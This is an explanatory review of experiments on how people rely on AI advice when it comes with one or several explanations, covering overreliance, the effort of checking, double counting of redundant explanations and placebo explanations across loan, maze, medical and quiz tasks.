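*The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2023) argues that people should examine a model through a sequence of explanations, each covering something the others leave out. The researchers tested this on 30 data-science practitioners, who acted as auditors of a model that predicted acute kidney injury in hospital patients with COVID-19. The auditors had to say whether the model's predictions for 12 patients were right. The researchers had chosen the patients so that half the predictions were wrong.

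Participants answered three times for each patient. The first screen showed one feature attribution. The second added a curve showing how the prediction would change if the most important variable took other values. The last added a second type of attribution and another curve.

| | First screen | Last screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.2% | 65.8% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |
| Wrong answers | 35.0% | 29.0% |
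| "Definitely" yes or no | 23.1% | 35.3% |

The rates of wrong answers in the table are 100% minus the other two rates. The fall in "I don't know" answers, which counted as failures, equals more than half of the 13.6-point gain in accuracy. Wrong answers fell too, so participants were not simply guessing where they had previously said they didn't know. They also became more confident, but the averages don't show how much of that increase was for correct answers.

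Everyone saw the screens in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times with the same explanation, so some of the improvement could come from extra time and two more chances to think. The choice of patients probably also favoured the fuller display. Three experts had first examined 24 patients with all the explanations available, and the researchers kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most.

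The task also gave these auditors little opportunity for short-circuiting, because the explanations were the evidence they had to judge, and there was no separate image or patient to neglect. More explanation may well help in this kind of audit but distract someone who needs to examine evidence outside the explanations.

In *Benefits of using multiple post-hoc explanations for Machine Learning* (2023), Boidot, Augereau and colleagues had people predict the winners of matches in the video game League of Legends with help from an AI. Their system combined LIME with similar past matches and a set of simple rules that approximated the model. Their poster on the work, *Benefits of using multiple (local) post-hoc explanation for Machine Learning* (2023), reports that explanations did not affect accuracy, even in combination. An earlier pilot, *Limits of XAI application-grounded evaluation*, tested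 SHAP alone on an e-sports prediction task and also did not show the benefit the researchers expected.

Boidot and colleagues suggest that the value of explanations may lie in how difficult a case seems and in what individual users prefer. They also highlight whether the user and the AI already agreed, since an explanation then has less to change. Even if accuracy stays the same, reliance could have changed in ways that offset each other.

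### Dashboards and conversations

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a dashboard that lets users choose among several explanation methods instead of showing them all at once. The 306 participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time.

The dashboard's five tabs contained a feature attribution, a counterfactual, the decision-tree path that led to the prediction, a plot of how one feature affects predictions in general, and a tool for trying out altered applications. Other participants used the same methods through a chatbot with fixed menus. A variant of this chatbot directed users back to the features they had named as important in their first answer. In a follow-up that was not preregistered, the researchers added a chatbot that ran on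 a large language model and accepted free-text questions.

The error rates below use the same calculation as those for the bird experiment.

| Interface | Underreliance | Overreliance | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 65% | 43% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 71% | 65% | 34 min |
| Menu chatbot | 40% | 77% | 67% | 52 min |
| Menu chatbot with user's criteria | 48% | 74% | 64% | 45 min |
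| Language-model chatbot | 52% | 89% | 63% | 62 min |

All four interfaces with explanations significantly increased overreliance, and overreliance was significantly higher with the language-model chatbot than with the dashboard. Only the basic menu chatbot significantly reduced underreliance compared with advice alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group was less accurate on average than the AI alone. The overreliance figures are noisy because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, and these counted only if the person had first answered correctly.

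The time people spent complicates the idea that they short-circuit to save time. People with the language-model chatbot took almost three times as long as people with advice alone, yet were the least likely to stick with a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Some of the extra time must have gone on typing questions and reading replies. People can evidently spend a long time with explanations without using them to check the advice.

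He and colleagues did not include a group with only one explanation method, so their results can't isolate the effect of offering several. Users also chose which methods to open, so some may not have seen all of them, although those using the chatbots had to view at least two.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that their participants overrelied because of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works in much more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion in 2002, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, then explain how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain.

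On this account, exploring the explanations made participants feel they knew how the loan system worked. They became more willing to follow its advice but no better at recognising when it was wrong. Some of the results are consistent with this. People who had used the dashboard or a menu chatbot rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people who received only advice, even though they were worse at resisting its errors. Participants who reported better understanding also tended to overrely on the system more.

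However, cause and effect could be reversed in that correlation. Participants filled in the questionnaires after the task, and someone who has just agreed with an AI on nearly every applicant may be inclined to say that it made sense. Trust also does not easily explain the overreliance, because the language-model group overrelied most but tended to report slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations. That difference in trust was not significant.

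The researchers also used a more objective measure of understanding, which compared the three features that people said had most influenced their own decisions with the features that SHAP ranked highest for the AI. The language-model group scored lowest. A low score might mean that someone had misunderstood the system, but it might equally mean that they understood the AI's priorities and used different ones.

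The 2023 experiment by Xuan and colleagues offers more direct evidence of misplaced confidence. People who read unsupported conclusions into an explanation were more confident than people who recognised its limits. Xuan and colleagues also cite Chromik and colleagues, who found that people drew conclusions about a model's general behaviour from attributions that applied only to single cases. But these findings don't show that several kinds of explanation produce a stronger illusion than one. Under the complementarity argument, the illusion should be weaker, because a second explanation should expose what the first left out.

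Rozenblit and Keil's method could test whether a combined explanation deepens the illusion of understanding. Researchers could show people one kind of explanation or several, ask them to rate how well they understand the loan system, and then have them explain how it would treat a new applicant before rating their understanding again. If the combination does deepen the illusion, ratings should fall further among the people who saw it.

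## How a fuller display can reduce checking

People who feel that they understand an AI system have less reason to check its advice. Checking also takes effort, and people may judge, without much conscious thought, that it isn't worthwhile. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. People can engage by doing the task themselves or by checking the AI's answer, while accepting the answer unchecked takes almost no effort.

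The account suggests why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. Suppose an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains this by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the total from the photograph, so the explanation gives people little new reason to check.

### A rule for when to check

A simple rule illustrates the account, although Vasconcelos and colleagues don't write it this way. A person checks the AI's answer if:

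q·d·V > c

Here q is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, and d is the chance that checking would reveal the error. V is the value of finding the error, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as V.

Suppose the family doctor with the photograph of the mole thinks the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that a careful look would reveal an error 60% of the time if there were one. Finding an error is worth 100 units to the doctor, and the effort of looking is equivalent to 8 units. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12, which is more than 8, so checking is worthwhile. Now suppose a fuller display halves the doctor's estimate of the chance of error, perhaps because several explanations feel like several separate confirmations. The expected benefit falls to 6, and checking is no longer worthwhile. If the other numbers stay the same, the doctor stops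 checking once the estimated chance of error drops below about 13%.

A fuller display could also change the cost of checking, as in these invented cases, where V is always 100:

| Display | q | d | c | Expected benefit | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single format | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| Fuller display that reassures | 0.1 | 0.6 | 8 | 6 | No |
| Fuller display that reassures but makes checking easier | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
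| Fuller display that makes checking harder | 0.2 | 0.6 | 14 | 12 | No |

People can trust an AI more and still check it if checking has become easy enough. They can also stop checking because there is too much to go through, even if they trust the AI no more than before.

Whether it is a mistake to stop checking depends on how accurately the doctor has estimated the AI's error rate. If the AI really is wrong only 10% of the time, accepting its advice without checking may be sensible when the doctor is busy, even though some errors will get through. The problem arises when the display lowers the doctor's estimate but the AI is no more accurate.

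The rule simplifies a lot, because people can check more or less thoroughly and don't do this multiplication at work. Under the rule, doctors may still skip checking a possible melanoma, because time pressure can make checking very hard even when catching an error is very valuable. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

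### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted path or as written directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully would discover the error.

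The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Solving a large maze takes much longer than following a highlighted path through it. Written directions save less effort because people have to trace every turn themselves.

The table shows how much more people overrelied in the first condition of each pair than in the second.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
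|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes vs easy mazes, with the suggestion alone | – | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Suggestion alone vs highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion alone vs highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion alone vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
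| Bonus of 1 cent vs bonus of 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These differences are in the statistical models' units, probably log-odds, rather than percentage points. If they are log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path as with it, and about 2.5 times as high with the smaller bonus as with the larger one.

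The results mostly fit the account. People overrelied more when the maze was harder to solve and less when the explanation was easier to check or a correct answer paid more. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. But the intervals for medium and hard mazes overlap considerably, so the evidence that the path helps more as mazes get harder is weaker than the separate results suggest.

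The results for written directions count against the simplest version of the short-circuiting claim, that the mere presence of an explanation reassures people. If that were true, people with written directions should have overrelied more than those with the suggestion alone. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found no difference between the two groups at any level of difficulty. The directions were tedious to check and seem to have neither helped nor harmed people.

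Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make errors impossible to miss. In one version, the highlighted path changed from red to blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI once they can plainly see it is wrong.

The last experiment measured how many credits 76 people would give up for an explanation. They chose between solving a maze with the suggestion alone, earning 100 credits (worth ten cents at most), and solving it with an explanation, earning fewer. The offer changed after each choice to find the point where the person valued both options equally. In medium mazes, people gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path than they did in easy mazes, and about 19 more than they did for written directions. They could have copied the suggested exit with or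 without the path, so they presumably wanted it for checking the suggestion.

The first three of the five experiments are not independent because they share participants, so the same people's results with the highlighted path appear in several comparisons. The fourth experiment again found a benefit from the path, this time with 114 new people, and the estimate was larger, at 2.47.

We also don't know how far the results extend beyond mazes. Before these experiments, the researchers had preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the AI highlighted its answer in the text. They stopped both early because the effect did not appear to be large. They suspect the longer passages weren't hard enough, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched for key words. That is plausible, but the best evidence for the account still comes from a task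 the researchers adopted after another had not shown a large effect.

A maze route is also an unusually good explanation because it contains everything a user needs to find an error. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to check than the task takes to do, and said they might need to build some.

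### Two kinds of effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people overrelied less when explanations were easier to use, whereas the short-circuiting claim is that people overrely more when a display makes the decision feel easier. These claims need not conflict, because they concern different kinds of effort.

An explanation can reduce the effort of verifying whether the AI is right, or the effort of deciding on an answer one is willing to give. A highlighted path through a maze makes verifying easier, because people only need to follow the line and look for a wall. A paragraph about a mole's asymmetry may only make deciding easier. It gives the doctor a reason to put in the patient's notes, but the doctor still has to study the photograph to find out whether the mole is harmless.

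In the rule above, making verification easier encourages checking because it lowers c, the effort of checking, and may raise d, the chance of finding an error. Making the decision easier may discourage checking by lowering q, the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, while leaving c and d unchanged.

The maze experiments changed c and V but were designed to keep trust steady. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, gave no feedback during the main task and always called the AI's answers "suggestions". The results therefore show what happens when checking becomes easier or more valuable, but not when a fuller display makes people more confident in the AI. None of the five experiments combined explanation formats.

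*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare maze solving to mathematical problems called NP-complete, which can take an extremely long time to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may require an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

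Most explanations don't work like this. A list of feature weights shows a loan officer which facts influenced the AI, but not whether the applicant will repay. If the weights match the officer's expectations, they may only confirm them, and if they don't, the officer may explain away the difference. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a feature attribution can sometimes expose an obvious fault. The heatmap in the chest X-ray experiment may have helped in this way when it highlighted an irrelevant part of the image.

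Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI performed better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is often a matter of degree.

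An experiment with large language models shows the difference between the two kinds of effort more directly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from an AI. Some of its replies gave only an answer. Others also included clickable links to sources, an explanation with supporting details, or both. The explanations gave reasons for the answer but did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it.

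Explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review similar research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and suggest that sources make verification easier, whereas explanations may make an answer "feel complete" without making it easier to evaluate.

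Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment were also more confident, and less likely to ask follow-up questions, when they had an explanation, sources or both. People may stop asking questions because they have become less careful or because they have found what they needed. The drop in questions also occurred with sources, which made people better at rejecting wrong answers, so it is not by itself a reliable sign of short-circuiting.

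Explanations sometimes helped by accident, when they contradicted themselves in ways that were easy to spot. Three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers did this, and people relied on those answers less than on incorrect answers with no explanation. Sources help only if they are accurate and people use them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the links.

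*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants who made more use of the evidence behind an AI's advice said they relied on the AI less, while those who made more use of its explanations said they relied on it more. These associations were fairly small and don't show which came first, since people who were already sceptical of the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

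### When an explanation replaces checking

Few researchers measure checking directly. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it. All 18 studies they classify examine reliance, but only six examine verification.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, by Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, provides the clearest record of where people looked. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, as they considered an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person saw six suggestions without explanations and six with short explanatory phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing".

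When explanations were shown, the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions and their explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. The researchers conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent verification. They compare the explanations to placebic ones, which reassure people by giving a reason, whatever its content.

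Any added text gives people something else to look at, so the plan's share of viewing time can fall even if people look at it for just as long. On average, people spent about 162 seconds looking at the three main regions of the screen in both versions, but their time on the plan fell from 124 seconds to 104, which suggests a real shift away from the plan. However, the times varied so much between people that the researchers found no reliable change in the time spent on any region.

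Even a real reduction in checking could be harmless if explanations help people check faster. A planner who reads that a change would reduce overstaffing knows which part of the plan to look at and may need less time to check it. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't score whether each one should have been accepted. On average, people accepted 4.44 of the six suggestions when explanations were absent and 4.50 when they were present. Three participants did not notice the explanations.

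Spillner and colleagues found that many people don't read an AI's explanations, though we would expect them to if explanations replaced checking. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, family background and other details. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Some also saw an explanation of which details had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as either highlighting on the table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

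The researchers hid an attention test in one explanation, which instructed participants to choose the wrong option. Of those who saw it, 87% failed. The obvious conclusion is that people were clicking through the study carelessly, and the researchers initially thought so too. They changed their minds for several reasons:

- These participants went on to pass an ordinary attention test in the questionnaire that followed the task.
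- Participants performed about as well as people who had done the task in a laboratory, and their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions.
- Quick answers were no less accurate. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds.
- The test appeared in the easiest case of the set. Everyone who saw it had already chosen the correct answer, and the AI agreed with them.

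The comparison of quick and slow answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because people probably answer easy cases quickly. Some participants may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. But participants' agreement with the AI is a good reason not to treat the failures as carelessness. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer.

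That roughly matches the checking rule's prediction. The AI was right 73% of the time, and participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be wrong about 16% of the time when the two agreed and 41% of the time when they disagreed. Checking is therefore much more useful after a disagreement. People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so agreement is less reassuring than this calculation implies.

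Spending more time with an explanation did not reliably improve people's judgement. They took 3.2 times as long over their final decision with the bar chart, and four times as long with the text, as they did with no explanation. Both formats also made them more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Among people without prior experience of AI, those who saw the text switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong. The text seems to have persuaded them almost regardless of whether the advice was good.

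Neither the nurse-scheduling study nor Spillner and colleagues' study tested a combined explanation. The eye tracking suggests that any explanation can draw attention away from the case, and the failed attention tests suggest that people may ignore explanations when they see no reason for doubt. Finding out whether several formats have a stronger effect than one would require comparing combined explanations with single-format ones.

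### When a display adds more explanation

In their quiz experiment, Kamei and colleagues compared four displays: no highlighting, one colour, two colours, and two colours with written reasons. Each of the 12 annotators saw 20 AI-written replies with each display and could check them against source documents.

One colour marked sentences that contradicted the documents, and the other marked sentences that the documents did not support. GPT-5 produced the warnings and classified 96.5% of sentences correctly.

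| Display | Quiz accuracy | Source openings per 20 replies | Self-rated critical reading (out of 7) | Average time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% | 9.33 | 5.25 | 153 s |
| One colour | 84.4% | 10.83 | 5.42 | 153 s |
| Two colours | 87.5% | 12.25 | 5.92 | 162 s |
| Two colours and written reasons | 86.9% | 9.08 | 5.42 | 166 s |

The times exclude replies on which annotators reached the five-minute limit. All three displays with highlighting clearly improved accuracy over the plain one. Adding more to the single-colour highlighting did not clearly improve accuracy further, but the sample was too small to rule out a gain.

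The annotators nevertheless ranked displays with more information as more useful, and the evidence for this trend was strong. Kamei and colleagues call this mismatch a performance-perception gap. Their ranking did not allow ties or measure how strongly the annotators preferred one display over another, so they may have preferred the fullest display only slightly.

Highlighting seems to have encouraged annotators to open the source documents more often, perhaps by showing them which sentences to check. Adding written reasons brought the number of openings back to about the level with no highlighting. Annotators' ratings of how critically they had read the replies rose and fell in a similar way. This pattern would be expected if people relied on the written reasons instead of opening the documents.

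The evidence that a fuller display reduces checking is exploratory. Kamei and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they describe their account of reduced inspection as tentative. Neither the drop in document openings nor the differences in ratings were statistically clear. A click also shows only that someone opened a document, not that they read it.

The colours and written reasons in this experiment were also unusual because they explained why a reply might be wrong, whereas most explanations in this field give reasons to believe the AI is right. Trusting this advice would have made an annotator more suspicious of the reply. Overreliance here would mean trusting GPT-5's warnings without checking them. The warnings were so accurate that the main experiment gave little opportunity to observe this.

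Written reasons do not always make people worse at catching errors. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that people given written reasons followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people given none. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that the reasons helped people tell good advice from bad.

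In Kamei and colleagues' study, fewer source openings may not have meant less checking. The panel with the written reasons also showed the relevant text from the source documents, which some annotators mentioned using as an excerpt of the evidence. Anyone who compared a suspect sentence with that text had checked it with much less effort than searching the documents would have taken, but had relied on GPT-5 to choose the right passage.

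## How several explanations can create unearned confidence

A combined explanation could make people think an AI is less likely to be wrong, and so less worth checking. They might count several explanations of one output as several pieces of evidence for it, or they might trust the output more just because a well-written explanation comes with it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the family doctor puts the odds that the AI is right about the mole at 4 to 1, or 80%, and then reads a plausible paragraph about the mole's ragged edge. If the system produces paragraphs this plausible twice as often when it is right as when it is wrong, the doctor's odds should double to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

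The display also has a heatmap of the same edge and a list of scores with the border at the top. Suppose that these two explanations, which describe the same model, pick out the border whenever the paragraph does. The doctor could then have predicted them from the paragraph, so they are fully redundant and the odds should stay at 8 to 1. But a doctor who counts each of them as new evidence will double the odds twice more, to 32 to 1, or 97%. The doctor's estimate of the chance of error falls from 11% to 3%, even though the AI's accuracy hasn't changed.

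For two explanations, E₁ and E₂, the correct calculation is:

odds after both = odds before × [P(E₁ | right) / P(E₁ | wrong)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, right) / P(E₂ | E₁, wrong)]

The last ratio compares how often the second explanation follows the first when the AI is right with how often it does so when the AI is wrong. If it always follows, the ratio is 1 and the second explanation adds no evidence. Double counting means leaving E₁ out of that ratio, as if the second explanation were independent of the first.

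Even the first explanation may not double the odds that an output is correct. GPT-4V wrote a plausible account of why a harmless mole was a melanoma, and if a system justifies its wrong outputs as well as its right ones, even its first explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Economists call this kind of mistake correlation neglect, which means treating sources as independent when they share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models it mathematically. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one judgement is available and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. If the AI had merely repeated the doctor's judgement, the chance would still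 be 6.5%, and a doctor who overlooked the repetition would be far too confident.

Extra information can't harm a perfect reasoner on average, since they could always ignore it. Amin and colleagues show that it can harm someone who neglects correlation. In a simple case of their model, a person has a prior estimate and one piece of evidence, both equally reliable, and should give each half the weight. If the AI repeats the evidence and the person counts it twice, the evidence gets two-thirds of the weight. If the prior estimate alone has an average squared error of 1, the person believes that the error has fallen from 0.50 to 0.33, but it has risen to 0.56.

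The harm depends on the overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With low overlap, even people who neglect correlation do better with the AI's help. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, but a strong enough one still helps. With high overlap, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

The model covers overlap between a person's information and an AI's, not overlap between several explanations, so it supports the double-counting argument only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a second explanation is riskiest when it mostly repeats the first. Xuan and colleagues also advised against pairing explanations that overlap heavily, though their concern was that such pairs would leave misunderstandings uncorrected.

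### Treating agreement as proof

The used-car experiment comes closest to testing double counting in people. Mishra and colleagues found that participants caught fewer of the AI's errors when they could see that its partial verdicts agreed. The partial and overall verdicts came from separate calls to the same model, so they looked like separate opinions but could share the same mistaken assumptions. Seeing the agreement also led participants to follow correct advice more often (80.0%, compared with 70.8% when the partial verdicts were hidden).

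Double counting predicts this result, but Mishra and colleagues note that participants may instead have gone along with the majority even when they had doubts. It is also hard to call the participants unreasonable. Agreement was uninformative in this experiment only because the researchers had chosen the cars that way, and participants got no feedback that could have shown them this.

Outside such an experiment, agreement can be worth following. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AI advisers. With three advisers, people switched to the AI's answer more often when the panel was unanimous than when it was split. In two of the tasks, predicting reoffending and dating outcomes, relying on a consensus also improved accuracy.

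People may not distinguish this kind of agreement from repetition. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after the researchers had told them that only independent support should count. If this carries over to AI, a label saying that all the explanations come from one model may do little to prevent unearned confidence.

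### Trusting an explanation because it is there

An explanation could also raise users' confidence without them weighing it as evidence. In 1978, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz found that people would let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier about as readily for an empty reason, such as needing to make copies, as for a real one, provided the favour was small. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites a study suggesting that people similarly take an AI's explanations as a general sign of competence, without evaluating what each one says. Explanations that are easy to read could strengthen this impression.

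Researchers can test for unearned confidence by showing people a placebo, an explanation that looks right but has no bearing on the case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used placebos as part of five experiments with 2,730 judgements, but all the judgements came from language models standing in for human readers. The models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had also written the explanations, and both are now well behind the best models.

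The judges assessed forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In the first experiment, they had to say which of four bands the forecast's error fell into, from under 5% to at least 30%. They always saw the forecast and the data behind it, with the following additions.

| Added to the forecast and its data | Correct judgements | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.8% | 3.33 |
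| Feature attribution | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| Model's accuracy figures | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| Feature attribution and accuracy figures | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| Both, with a written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.81), but the differences in confidence were mostly clear. The attribution alone raised confidence by 0.08 and the accuracy figures alone by 0.17, but together they raised it by 0.48. Average confidence in wrong judgements rose from 3.46 with no additions to 3.90 with the fullest display. If accuracy figures count as an explanation format, this pattern is consistent with the idea that combining formats creates unearned confidence. The written explanation added little to the other two (p = 0.62).

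In the second experiment, every judge saw the attribution and accuracy figures. Some also saw a written explanation of the forecast, and others saw a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence depended on the presence of text and not on its content. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The increase with the placebo was borderline (p = 0.051), and the failure to find a difference between the real explanation and the placebo (p = 0.12) doesn't show that they had the same effect.

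In the last experiment, the researchers made the forecasts misleading by altering the past consumption figures so that they were too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones. More worryingly, the judges flagged only 15% of these forecasts as unreliable when they had a written explanation, compared with 30% without one. They also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts with the text, 98.3% compared with 95.0%. In the researchers' statistical model, the text roughly tripled the odds that a judge would call a forecast reliable, for both misleading and normal forecasts, though the estimate for normal ones was less certain. The explanations seem to have reassured the judges whether or not the forecast was reliable.

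Text can persuade language models, but they don't get tired or bored, and their confidence ratings may not reflect anything like a person's feeling of certainty. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent text might sway people even more easily than models, but their experiments can't show whether this is true.

### Evidence from people

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured confidence before and after each piece of AI help. They asked 27 master's students to solve visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer after each piece of help.

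| | Accuracy | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but didn't raise confidence. Confidence rose only after the explanation, which didn't improve accuracy. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but small, and some of it may have come from seeing the puzzle again, since no group answered a third time without an explanation.

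Other experiments found no such increase in confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 whether people saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or no explanation. The hospital staff in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* were also no more confident with explanations, although four of them linked the explanations to greater trust or willingness to follow the advice.

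Reliance on an AI can rise even if reported confidence doesn't. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative explanation of similar length. The researchers expected more persuasive narratives to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy.

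Neither accuracy nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy differed significantly between the four displays. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral narrative than with the prediction alone, so persuasive wording was evidently not needed to increase reliance. The increase was smaller and less certain with the persuasive narrative, and it tapered off with the extreme one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

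An exploratory analysis found that much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why relying more on a mostly accurate AI did not improve accuracy. Reliance increased even though participants learned the right answer after every case. However, even the neutral narratives gave reasons, and the study had no placebo, so people may have been responding to the content and not just to the presence of text.

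Cohen and colleagues also looked separately at the AI's errors. In their second experiment, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles, either alone or with one of four AI displays. The AI was right on six. When it was wrong, students with a written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students given figures showing the AI's confidence in each option. The test across all four displays fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). These two displays also used different AI models, so one group may have faced errors that were harder to spot.

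Their third experiment, with 80 students and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, had the opposite result.

| Display | Correct advice followed | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Confidence figures | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

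With the language model's explanations, students followed more of the correct advice, corrected more errors and outperformed the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. Fluent explanations therefore don't always mislead people. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written tasks. A student can compare each step of a written argument with the question, but has to translate a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The models and the quality of their explanations also differed between the experiments, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference in results.

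*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) also tested explanations of answers to verbal questions, with less encouraging results. The 136 participants read short passages and judged whether an AI's answers to questions about the passages were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The study tested highlighting and written explanations on different questions, so each set of questions had its own comparison group that saw no explanation.

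| Question set | Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | None | 79.2% |
| Highlighting | Integrated gradients, a feature attribution method | 80.8% |
| Highlighting | Conservative LRP, another attribution method | 72.5% |
| Highlighting | Words chosen by people | 71.9% |
| Highlighting | The AI's answer only | 71.7% |
| Text | None | 72.5% |
| Text | Written by people | 76.7% |
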